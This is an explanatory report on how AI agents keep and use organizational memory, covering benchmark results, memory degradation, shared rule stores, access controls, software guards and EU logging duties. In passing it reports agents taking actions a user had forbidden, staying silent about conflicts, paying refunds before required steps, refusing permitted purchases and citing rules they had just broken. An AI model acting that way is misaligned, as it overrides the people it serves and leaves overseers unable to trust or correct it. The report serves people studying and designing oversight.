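A store of dated facts has three entries, one for each period, so the agent can work out that the limit in July was 30 days. It may still wrongly refuse the return of the kettle that another customer bought on May 25 and brought back on July 20, 56 days later. The June memo exempted earlier purchases in its fourth paragraph, and a model that condensed the memo to "30 days from June 1" would have dropped that exemption.

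A store of whole documents keeps the exemption, the reason for the reversal and the director's name, but the agent has to find the right documents, read them correctly and process much more text.

| Question | Overwriting store | Dated facts | Whole documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the limit now? | Correct | Correct | Correct if the agent finds the September memo |
| Was the shop right to refuse the mixer? | Probably wrong | Correct | Correct if the agent finds the June memo |
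| Was the kettle refundable on July 20? | Correct, but by luck | Probably wrong | Correct if the agent reads the exemption |
| Who approved the reversal, and why? | No answer | Probably no answer | Correct if the agent finds the September memo |

Yehia and colleagues cite the memory product Mem0 as an example of overwriting and its rival Zep as an example of storing facts with dates. Their own system, Mem++, keeps whole documents. When a question specifies a past date, Mem++ searches only documents from that date or earlier. For a question about July 20, it searches the March page and the June memo, so the September memo cannot mislead the model.

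### Results on OrgMemBench

Yehia and colleagues compared these systems on OrgMemBench, a test that Jack Gardner released in 2026. It has 73 questions about 443 documents, which cover 18 simulated months at one fictional organization and include later decisions that revise earlier ones. A language model grades each answer against a list of points the answer should cover and gives partial credit.

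These are the scores out of 100 when GPT-4.1 mini wrote the answers. Plain retrieval means searching passages of the original documents by similarity.

| System | Overall | Replaced decisions | Past dates | Contradictions | Chains of justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem++ (whole documents) | 57.6 | 67.7 | 83.0 | 47.2 | 21.5 |
| Plain retrieval | 55.0 | 66.1 | 40.9 | 75.4 | 19.6 |
| A-Mem (linked notes) | 44.5 | 58.3 | 36.5 | 43.5 | 20.7 |
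| gbrain (extracted facts and links) | 43.2 | 54.8 | 48.5 | 22.9 | 22.7 |
| Zep (dated facts) | 41.0 | 31.4 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 20.7 |
| Mem0 (facts) | 36.9 | 40.8 | 25.1 | 52.8 | 14.4 |
| Full history in the prompt | 17.8 | 0.0 | 33.0 | 8.3 | 22.7 |

Mem++ outscored plain retrieval overall only because of the 15 questions about past dates. On the other 58 questions, plain retrieval averaged 58.6 and Mem++ averaged 51.0, as calculated from the category scores. The comparison did not include plain retrieval with a date filter, which would be easy to build and might have scored highest.

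Plain retrieval also did much better on contradictions, though there were only six such questions and its lead amounts to less than two of them. One possible reason is that Mem++ computes each document's embedding from only the first 256 word fragments, while plain retrieval embeds each passage separately. A similarity search in Mem++ could therefore miss a conflict further down a document, such as the one in the fourth paragraph of the June memo.

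No system scored above 23 on chains of justification, which test whether a system can give the reasons behind a decision. Keeping the documents didn't make these models good at explaining decisions, but an agent can't explain a decision if its memory has dropped the reasons.

The very low score for the full history is probably misleading. The benchmark passes only the first 40,000 characters of context to the answering model. The study's token counts imply that this limit also applied to the full history, in which case the model received about 4% of it. That would also explain the score of zero on replaced decisions.

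The small lead of Mem++ is weak evidence for other reasons too. The study used few questions and an invented organization, and Yehia and colleagues were testing their own system. With an older model, GPT-4o mini, writing the answers, Mem++ led plain retrieval by only 0.8 points, while scores differed by up to 4.4 points between runs that gave that model the same documents. With a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mem++ scored 57.0, so a stronger answering model did not help it. The study gives no score for plain retrieval with that model.

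The benchmark supplied no author field, so the test could not show whether showing a document's author helps a model distinguish a decision from an opinion. An optional step that marked old documents as superseded brought no improvement, but the marks had little chance to help because the search ignored them.

Plain retrieval's lead over the systems that condense documents is more convincing, at 10 points or more. A company would need a good reason to replace its original text with extracted facts.

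### Keeping old facts alongside new ones

Mem0 has reached a similar conclusion about its own product. Until 2026, a model compared each new fact with those already in memory and could update or delete the old ones. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains why the company stopped doing this: "Overwrites sometimes erased key information from the original fact." The new version only adds facts, so if a user moves from New York to San Francisco, both cities stay on record. Yehia and colleagues describe the older design but do not say which version they ran, so their score may not apply to the current product.

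The new version did far better in the company's own tests. On LongMemEval, which tests memory across many conversations, its score for questions about time rose from 51.1 to 97.0. But Mem0 also changed its search method, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the gain came from keeping old facts.

The new version still has difficulty with contradictions. On BEAM, a test with histories of up to 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), it scored 35.7 on contradictions in the shorter histories and 32.5 in the longest. Keeping both facts prevents the loss, but the answering model must then identify which one applies, and it often fails.

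Mem0 now also stores what the agent reports, such as having booked a flight, and gives it the same weight as what the user says. This is useful if the booking went through, but if it failed, the memory contains a false statement whose only source is the agent.

### Agents that repeat their own mistakes

Agents often store records of past work as examples for later tasks. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that an agent tends to copy the outputs in these examples, including their errors, and does so more closely when the new task is more similar to the stored one. If the agent then stored the new output, the error could spread to later tasks.

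They tested three agents, which answered questions about health records, planned a car's path and identified attacks on a computer network. Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini. These are the percentages of tasks the agents got right under different rules for adding records:

| Records added | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
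| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything the agent did | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Work that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents did worse when they stored all their work than when they learned nothing from it. Storing only correct work was best for all three agents, but this required an answer key, which few companies have. When a language model approved what to store, its checks were not strict enough for the driving agent, which did worse than with its original examples. A company could get closer to the best result by having staff check a sample of the agent's work and storing only what they approve.

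Deleting a bad note may not remove the error. Suppose the kitchen chain's agent refuses a customer who has no receipt and notes "no refund without a receipt", although the policy also accepts a card statement. It then refuses every such customer for a month. A supervisor finds and deletes the note, but the logs still contain a month of refusals. The next time the agent reviews them for lessons, it could easily write the same rule again.

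In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this "error reproduction". They tested an agent that keeps records of what it did and how each task turned out, but no lasting rules. For each new task, it can write guidance from similar records, and it discards that guidance afterwards. Across three simulated environments and three open models, it succeeded at 59.9% of tasks on average, compared with 53.5% for agents that reused the records directly and 49.0% for agents that stored rules.

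In a more direct comparison, agents wrote the same kind of guidance but either discarded or kept it. Keeping it lowered success in all four settings, from 96.0% to 92.7% in the mildest case and from 54.7% to 26.7% in the worst, which is good evidence against storing such rules automatically. The evidence that agents reproduce past errors is weaker, because Wang and colleagues found only an association between old rules and later ones. Their method would not fully solve the receipt problem, since the agent could infer the same bad advice from a month of refusals unless the supervisor also marked those refusals as mistakes.

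A note can be wrong from the start, even if the agent made no mistake in its work. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) examined 400 notes that models had written about earlier conversations. Between 17% and 21% remained unsupported after a wider search of the conversation. Typical errors included changed dates, plans recorded as events that had happened, and added causes. For example, a note that a user moved to Boston because of a new job needs evidence of the move, the job and the connection between them.

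Checking a note against its citations is a poor safeguard. About 60% of the notes whose citations seemed inadequate had support elsewhere in the conversation, so a strict checker would reject many good notes. Yet Liu and Zhao's three checker models approved 59% to 89% of the unsupported notes, depending on the model and method. The checkers were mid-sized open models, and other models produced the reference labels, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a company should not assume that having one model check another's notes will catch most false notes.

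### Notes that get worse with each revision

Some agents keep one set of notes and rewrite it after every task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated e-mail and other applications. After 60 updates, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved without any notes.

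This is one case, but the remedy, a system called ACE, is sensible. ACE stores many short, numbered items and counts how often each has helped or misled the agent. A model proposes new items, and ordinary software adds them to the list, so no single update can replace everything.

Storing memories as separate items doesn't prevent a slower decline. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested seven memory systems, including ACE, and the performance of each peaked and then declined in at least one setting. In their clearest experiment, GPT-5.4 solved 19 visual puzzles without notes. It then revised a set of notes after seeing each correct solution. After ten rounds, it solved 10 of the same 19 puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

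In ten repeats of the experiment on a wider set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds. This drop is smaller, but the figure is more reliable because it doesn't depend on puzzles the model had already solved perfectly.

Newer models had the same trouble when they managed their own notes and could inspect, revise or delete anything:

| Model | Accuracy without notes | Best accuracy with notes | Accuracy after 400 steps |
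|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Measuring the decline from each model's best score, chosen afterwards, makes it look somewhat larger than it was. But only Claude Sonnet 5 finished with a higher score than it would have had without notes.

To find the cause, the researchers restricted how GPT-5.4 could update its notes. Rewriting did the most damage. Accuracy was 43.2% when the model could rewrite existing notes and 50.0% when it could only add new ones. Deleting helped, and accuracy reached 64.0% when the model could add and delete but not rewrite. Accuracy was highest, at 76.6%, when the model kept the original records.

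Rewritten notes worked well for Skyway Air's support agent, but its builder updated them only five times and had the airline's documents to work from. An agent that revises its notes hundreds of times is mostly condensing its own earlier summaries, and each revision can drop a condition that later matters.

The original puzzle records worked well, but Xiong and colleagues found that storing everything was harmful. The results probably differ because the puzzle records contained correct solutions, while the agents in the other study stored their own unchecked work. Original records are therefore worth keeping as evidence, but somebody should check them before an agent uses them as examples.

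Companies also lack a simple warning sign that an agent's memory is declining. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) found that how similar the stored entries have become to one another does not predict the decline, even though an agent may find it hard to pick the right entry from many that are nearly alike. It is safer to give the agent the same test cases every month and restore an earlier copy of its notes if the results get worse.

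### When memory conflicts with a written procedure

An agent may receive both its stored notes and the company's official procedure, and the two can conflict. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, wrote 52 such conflicts. In one, memory records that the user's software always goes to an old server, but the procedure requires the new one. The user only asks the agent to start the deployment. Pandey tested three open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on these cases in 1,383 runs.

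The models did not consistently follow either source. Depending on the model and the type of conflict, they followed the procedure in 28% to 97% of the runs with a clear outcome. The models differed most when the user had forbidden an action that the procedure required, such as migrating a database without approval. Llama 3.3 70B took the action in 97% of these runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 28%.

In conflicts about facts or working methods, all three models also followed the procedure more often when it came immediately before the user's request. The largest increase was for Llama 3.1 8B, from 48% to 76%. A company's choice of server should not depend on the order in which software assembles a prompt.

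Pandey then added an instruction that the procedure must always take precedence. The two larger models complied more often or about as often as before, but in some types of conflict they still followed memory in up to 17% of runs. The instruction also made GPT-OSS-20B take the forbidden actions in 90% of runs, up from 28%, though the instruction did not mention permissions.

A better rule would treat limits and permissions differently. The official procedure should decide matters such as which server to use or how long customers have to return goods. But if memory records that somebody has forbidden an action, the agent should stop and ask, because a delayed migration is usually easier to fix than an unwanted one. Nobody should be able to give an agent new permissions through a remark that ends up in its notes.

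The models gave no sign of the conflict in 89% of runs, and when they acted through a tool they almost never wrote any text. These results probably overstate the problem, because the test seems to have ended with the tool call, and a working agent usually reports back afterwards. Pandey also wrote all the cases alone, and stronger models may behave differently. Even so, a supervisor can't rely on the agent to report a conflict. Software could compare the notes with the procedure before the agent starts and send any conflict to a person.

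### The rule today and the rule as it was

The case for keeping old versions seems to conflict with evidence that removing them helps. GPT-5.4 did better when it could delete notes, and Skyway's support agents did worse when they held many outdated versions of the rules. Xiong and colleagues found that deleting records that had repeatedly led to bad results raised the health-record agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7%. But the benefit depended on choosing the right records to delete. When a language model judged the records without seeing the correct answers, the same method lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

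These findings are compatible because the records serve different purposes. An agent handling a refund today needs only the current rules, and could apply any other version by mistake. A supervisor investigating the July refusal needs the rule as it stood in July. Mem++ and Zep did far better than the other systems on OrgMemBench's questions about past dates.

A single store can serve both purposes if it hides old rules instead of deleting them. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes such a store, in which each fact has a start date, an end date and a link to whatever replaced it. Ordinary searches return only facts that are currently valid. Kluge and Gronau similarly recommend that organizations remove the prompts that bring an old routine to mind but keep the knowledge itself.

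An earlier version of the system also merged nearly identical facts. It did worse than plain retrieval on questions about unchanged facts, because merging removed details needed to answer later questions. The final version keeps such facts separate and retires one only when a newer fact contradicts it. The study did not test questions about past dates, so its evidence supports using the design to look up current rules, but not yet for investigations.

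Deciding when a rule has ended can be hard. A system that retired the March rule when the June memo arrived would have refused the kettle, which the memo exempted. A system might also mistake the shop manager's remark about 45 days for a new policy and retire the real one. The old rule is still in the memory store, so someone can restore it once a customer or employee notices the mistake.

An investigator also needs to know when each document reached the agent. Suppose the September 1 memo entered the agent's index only on September 8, and on September 4 the agent refused to refund a toaster bought 40 days earlier. The refusal violated the new rule, but the agent had correctly applied the latest rule it had. If the memory store records only when the rule took effect, the refusal looks like a reasoning error, and the company may spend weeks adjusting the model instead of indexing its memos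 sooner.

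## Proposals for company records that agents can use and supervisors can check

Ordinary policy pages often don't show when a rule took effect, who owns it or which rule it replaced. Kirchdorfer and colleagues at SAP Signavio propose that all of a company's agents share a collection of rules, with people approving changes to it.

### One set of rules for every agent

A company could instead write the rules into each agent's instructions, or give each agent its own search index. Kirchdorfer and colleagues argue that this stops working in large organizations, where they expect thousands of agents to work at once. If such a company lowers the price difference it accepts on invoices from €250 to €100, somebody has to find every copy of the old limit. With a shared memory, one edit reaches all the agents.

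They list nine requirements for a memory of this kind:

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Many kinds of source | The memory draws on policies, process diagrams, manuals and past cases |
| Small units | Each rule stands alone, so people can find, compare and change it |
| Conflict detection | The system helps people find and resolve rules that disagree |
| Traceability | Each rule has a link to its source document |
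| Retrieval by context | An agent receives the rules for its task and not unrelated ones |
| Speed | Looking up a rule does not hold up the work |
| Adaptation | The memory changes with new policies and with lessons from past cases |
| Human control | Rules have owners, and people approve changes |
| Scale | Many agents and departments can share the same memory |

Shared rules also spread mistakes. If somebody mistakenly enters the new invoice limit as €1,000, every agent that handles invoices will apply it. If each agent had separate instructions, the mistake might affect only one, and someone could notice that it disagreed with the others. Changes to shared memory therefore need more careful approval than changes to a single agent's instructions.

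### From a document to a rule

The proposal breaks documents into "process atoms", each of which contains one rule, constraint or responsibility. One example comes from a finance directive about cost centers, the budgets to which a company charges its purchases:

| Part of the atom | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Every purchase request needs a cost center |
| Source | Finance Control Directive, Section 3 |
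| When it applies | All purchase requests, throughout the company |
| Action | Reject a request without a valid cost center |
| Purpose | Make spending traceable for budgeting and audits |

Tags link the atom to a department, document type and business process. They help when two subsidiaries have similarly worded rules, because a similarity search may not distinguish one subsidiary's rule from the other's.

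The kitchen chain's June memo would become two atoms, one with a 30-day refund limit for purchases from June 1 and one with a 60-day limit for earlier purchases. Even if an agent retrieved only the first, the "when it applies" part would stop it from using the 30-day limit for the kettle bought in May. This works only if the software that reads the memo extracts the exception in the fourth paragraph.

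New rules start as candidate atoms that software extracts from a document. A program called the Global Curator checks that each candidate has a clear scope and contains only one rule. It then compares the candidates with the existing memory to find duplicates and conflicts, and proposes a group of additions, changes and deletions. A human expert reviews the proposal and its sources, and can accept, edit or reject each change. For example, finance staff might approve the cost center rule, while compliance staff might approve rules that come from regulations.

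This process could have caught the guess about audit logs at Redwood, the simulated company where all seven builders wrote an unsupported team name into their agents' notes. An expert who opened the cited source would have seen that the owner was still "pending", though the rule looked plausible from the atom alone.

When an agent starts a task, it sends a search program a description of the case, including the process, the agent's role, the part of the company and the details of the request. The program uses the tags to narrow down the atoms, then picks from those left by similarity or with a language model. The aim is to supply the smallest set of rules that is enough for the task.

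The atoms' core parts don't include a version, a start date or an owner, although ownership is among the nine requirements. A supervisor would need all three, so a working product would have to add them.

### The purchasing test

Kirchdorfer and colleagues tried a prototype on a simulated purchasing assistant. They wrote nine PDF documents for an invented company. Five were about purchasing and contained 11 rules, and the other four were distractions from departments such as human resources. In ten scenarios, an employee asked the agent to buy something. The agent had to create a purchase request with the right material, quantity and supplier, or refuse if the purchase broke a rule.

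These are the percentages of correct outcomes, with four attempts at each scenario:

| What the agent could use | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No company records | 30% | 30% |
| The five passages most similar to the request | 70% | 80% |
| Organizational memory | 88% | 95% |

In one scenario, an employee asked for notebooks without giving a cost center. The similarity search missed the cost center rule because the finance policy isn't about notebooks, and the agent created the request. The organizational memory supplied the rule because the rule applies to all purchases.

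This is encouraging but weak evidence. The memory's lead over similarity search was six or seven attempts out of 40, and the 40 attempts covered only ten different requests. The search was also limited to five passages of about 600 characters each, so the memory might not have beaten a better search. Kirchdorfer and colleagues excluded an agent that could read all the documents as unrealistic for a large company. But they had only nine documents, and at the simulated airline, agents that browsed whole documents did better than agents with a search index.

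The test did not measure human approval either. Most of the remaining errors were refusals of permitted purchases, caused by an atom whose scope was too broad. A careful reviewer might have noticed this, but nobody knows how often reviewers would catch such a problem with hundreds of atoms to read.

Kirchdorfer and colleagues say they have not shown that the idea works in a real company with many overlapping policies, conflicting sources and old documents. They also leave open how experts in a large organization can govern such a memory efficiently. These gaps matter because a company with nine consistent documents has little need for a shared memory.

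### A leave request with conflicting records

Suppose Dana works at the kitchen chain's airport shop. On November 2, 2026, she asks the company's agent for leave from December 14 to 18. The agent finds four relevant records:

| Record | Content | In force | Owner or approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old handbook page, version 2 | Leave at any time of year with two weeks' notice | March 1, 2023 to December 31, 2024 | Head of personnel |
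| Company leave policy, version 3 | Four weeks' notice, and shops may set stricter rules for busy periods | Since January 1, 2025 | Head of personnel |
| Airport shop rule, version 1 | No leave from December 10 to 31 unless the regional director agrees | Since September 1, 2025 | Airport shop manager |
| Past exception | One employee may take December 15 to 19, 2025 off | That week only | Regional director |

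The old page and last year's exception both suggest that Dana can have the week off. She has also given six weeks' notice, which is enough under the company policy. But that policy lets shops set stricter rules, and the airport shop does not normally allow leave in those weeks. The agent should not approve the request. It should explain the airport rule to Dana and offer to send her request to the regional director, who can make an exception.

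A personnel officer checking this decision needs the exact sentence from the airport rule, in the version the agent read. A link to the current page isn't enough, because the shop manager may have edited it since. The dates show that the airport rule was in force in November and that the handbook page was not. With such dates, the Amazon engineer who followed outdated advice might also have noticed that it was outdated. If the wording is unclear, the officer can ask the owner what it means.

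The officer also needs to see the company policy, even though the airport rule decides the case. Without the policy, she can't tell whether a shop manager had the authority to be stricter than head office.

The agent should also show the records that support the opposite decision. If it cites only the airport rule, the officer may first hear of last year's exception from Dana, who probably remembers which colleague was away. The officer would then have to start again, and Dana could reasonably think that nobody had looked at her request properly.

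An agent that learns from earlier cases could take one approved exception as permission for everybody. Kirchdorfer and colleagues suggest that when experts repeatedly correct agents in the same way, the correction should become a candidate for a new rule. That is sensible, but the regional director made one decision about one employee. If the record lists the approver, the employee covered and an end date, software can avoid applying the exception to other people. If the director grants five more exceptions, somebody should ask the shop manager whether the rule is too strict.

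Software should compile this list from a log of what the agent opened, rather than asking the agent to explain itself afterwards. In the tests by Panavas and colleagues, agents often cited the handbook sections they had just broken. A log can show that the airport rule was in the model's context, but not that the model relied on it. The officer can still judge whether the decision was right, which is what matters to Dana. The log should also list the collections the agent searched, because finding no contradiction means little if the search left out the managers' e-mail.

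### Access by reader and purpose

The director approved last year's exception because the employee's child was in the hospital. The personnel officer may need to know this, but Dana has no right to. If the agent can open every personnel file, it could reveal the reason while explaining why Dana's case is different. Before the model writes her answer, the company's software should therefore remove anything Dana isn't allowed to see.

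Access to a record should depend on why it is needed as well as who is asking. A personnel officer may need a doctor's note to arrange an employee's sick leave, but the note should not appear when she asks the agent to compare candidates for promotion. She has permission to open the file in both cases, so a system that checks only permissions would let the agent use the note for both tasks.

Existing permissions are often too broad even for the first kind of check. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's e-mail and files, is designed to show employees only what they already have permission to view. But according to *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), many employees can view far more than anyone intended, because sites are open to the whole company or nobody has reviewed group memberships for years. In the TikTok sketch that the article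 discusses, a fictional employee asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February.

Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells software for controlling agents, told John that he has seen many real cases of agents revealing information to the wrong employees. He has a commercial interest and gave no figures, but his explanation is convincing. Companies relied on the effort of searching to keep curious employees out of files they technically had access to, and agents remove that effort. Microsoft itself lists such oversharing among the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

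A fault in early 2026 affected Microsoft's control over purpose, which lets a company label an e-mail as confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing it. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a February 3 advisory in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" for letting Copilot pick up labeled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Copilot Chat could then summarize them. Customers first reported the problem on January 21, and Microsoft was distributing a fix by February 10.

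The folders belonged to the users themselves, so the fault as Microsoft described it did not open one employee's mailbox to another. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* made it sound like a break-in by describing Copilot as reading e-mails "without proper authorization". TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that Copilot could presumably read whole threads, including incoming messages.

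The harm was that an AI tool processed messages a company had decided to keep from it. An employee could then have pasted a summary into a presentation without realizing that part of it came from a confidential draft. We can't tell how often anything like this happened because, according to TechInformed, public copies of Microsoft's incident notices don't give the date the defect began or the number of customers and emails it affected.

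Companies can test such controls. After the fix, the writer at Office365ITPros sent a labeled message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. He thought Microsoft should obviously have tested the Sent Items folder. A company could repeat his test in every folder after each update. Copilot's reply was harmless because he had written the message himself, but if a different employee had asked about a secret merger, the same reply would have confirmed that the company had confidential information about one.

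Labels can also follow information into new documents. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, reports that since July 1, 2026, files generated by Copilot have inherited the strictest label among their sources. He asked Copilot to write a report about an invented acquisition, and the report was labeled "Highly Confidential" although he had not set a label. This would help with the presentation, but only if somebody had already labeled the draft.

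### Software that enforces the order of steps

Good records and the right permissions still don't ensure that an agent follows a rule. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a study by the makers of the agent product Skilder, the policy for a failed service required agents to offer a free extension, then a credit, and allowed a refund only if the customer declined both. Agents almost always retrieved the policy but often skipped the credit.

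To prevent early refunds, the researchers added a guard to some of the agents. This was ordinary software that blocked the refund until the agent had created a ticket and recorded both offers. Six models made five attempts each with every design:

| Design | Refund paid too early | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|
| All tools available, no guard | 9 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| All tools available, guard | 0 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
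| Tools and policy limited by role, no guard | 5 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Tools and policy limited by role, guard | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Several specialist agents, no guard | 18 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

A working guard necessarily prevents all early refunds, so the agents' behavior after being blocked is more informative. The guard blocked a refund in 20 attempts across the two designs. In 14 of these, the agent went back, completed the missing steps and paid a valid refund. In the other six, the agent did not recover, which is why the role-based agents finished no more tasks with the guard than without it.

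The guard worked equally well without Skilder's roles, so a company could add one to whatever system it has. The roles may have helped somewhat on their own, but the difference between nine early refunds and five could easily be chance. The company was testing its own design in a simulation, although ordinary software scored the results from recorded actions.

A guard's usefulness depends on which facts it can check. It can confirm that the agent recorded a credit offer, but not that the customer received or understood it. A guard is also another copy of the rule, so somebody has to update it if the company stops offering credits.

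In Dana's case, the personnel system could block leave at the airport shop between December 10 and 31 unless the regional director approved it. If an agent misread the old handbook page and tried to book the week, the booking would fail and reveal the error before Dana bought a plane ticket.

### Legal duties to keep logs and records

European law will soon require some organizations to keep part of this evidence. Under the AI Act text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organizations using "high-risk" systems must keep the automatic logs that they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

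The article also requires organizations to assign supervision to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

These duties do not apply yet because an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the law came into force on July 27, 2026. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives December 2, 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, some of which involve employment. The rules for AI built into regulated products start on August 2, 2028.

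It is unclear whether Dana's leave agent would count as high-risk. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the question on May 19, 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that the test for employment tools is whether they materially influence decisions, and that a tool can qualify even if a manager formally decides. Its examples are choosing job candidates and evaluating workers, which affect people more than a week's leave does. An employer that is unsure would be wise to keep the logs anyway.

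The supplier may hold some of the logs. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* quotes the amended Act, which requires suppliers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control. A company that may later have to explain a decision should make sure its contract gives it access to those logs.

Six months is a short time for many disputes. In 2013, GM's engineers were still trying to find out what a colleague had approved in 2006. Article 26 also mentions logs but not the documents the system read. A log entry showing that the agent opened version 1 of the airport rule is of little use unless the company kept that version.

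Companies may also have trouble proving that anyone supervised the system. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, the privacy professionals' association IAPP warns that an organizational chart is not enough to prove supervision. It recommends documenting a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the events that trigger a review, how to escalate problems, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. For the leave agent, this documentation could fit on one page.

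Public bodies often have broader duties. The Federal Records Act of 1950 requires US federal agencies to document their policies and decisions, and they may not destroy records without authorization from the National Archives. The law covers recorded information in any form, so an agency should assume that an AI agent's log of a decision can be a federal record.

### Upkeep, queues, privacy and routine approval

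Keeping rules up to date takes less time than one might expect. If a company has 3,000 rules and an expert spends 15 minutes a year on each, the total is 750 hours, a little under half of one person's working year. But no single person knows all the rules, so the work falls to dozens of managers with other jobs, which is how NASA's lessons database came to be neglected. Rules also lose their owners when people leave, so it is safer to assign the airport rule to whoever manages the airport shop than to a manager by name.

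Requiring approval can itself leave the rules out of date. Suppose staff and software propose 50 changes a week, and the experts can review only 40. After 12 weeks, 120 changes are waiting, and a new one takes three weeks to reach the agents. During those weeks the agents follow old rules that still look official. A company could reduce the harm by flagging a rule as soon as somebody proposes changing it, so that agents send affected cases to a person. It could also let trivial changes through without review, but somebody has to decide which ones are trivial, and the exception in the June memo would have been easy to overlook.

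Keeping better evidence about decisions also means storing more personal data. The log of Dana's request might include her reasons for wanting the week off, and the log of last year's exception might mention a sick child. Supervisors can usually do their work without these details. The log can refer to a protected file instead of copying from it, and the company can delete entries on a fixed schedule once the period required by law and any dispute are over. Deleting them too early protects privacy but could leave an employee who complains later without evidence.

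Reviewers may stop paying attention, and this is hard to detect. Suppose 2% of the proposed rules are wrong. A reviewer who approves everything without reading will be right 98% of the time, so her record will look excellent. On four consecutive days, senior doctors signed the notes of the woman who never received her heparin, so a signature is not good evidence that someone has checked the content.

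A company can measure a reviewer's attention by mixing known errors into the queue. If she finds 12 of 20 planted errors, she probably catches about 60% of similar real ones. If 1,000 proposals contained 20 real errors, about eight would get through. The 60% estimate will be too high if the planted errors, such as a refund period of 600 days, are easier to spot than real ones. The company must also remove any planted errors she approves before they reach an agent.

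Reviewing fewer decisions more thoroughly would probably help too. The personnel officer could check all the refusals, every case with conflicting records and a random sample of the rest, instead of examining every request for a free week in March. She could decide some of the sampled requests herself before seeing the agent's answers. That takes longer, but it keeps her familiar with the rules, which she will need when the agent is wrong.
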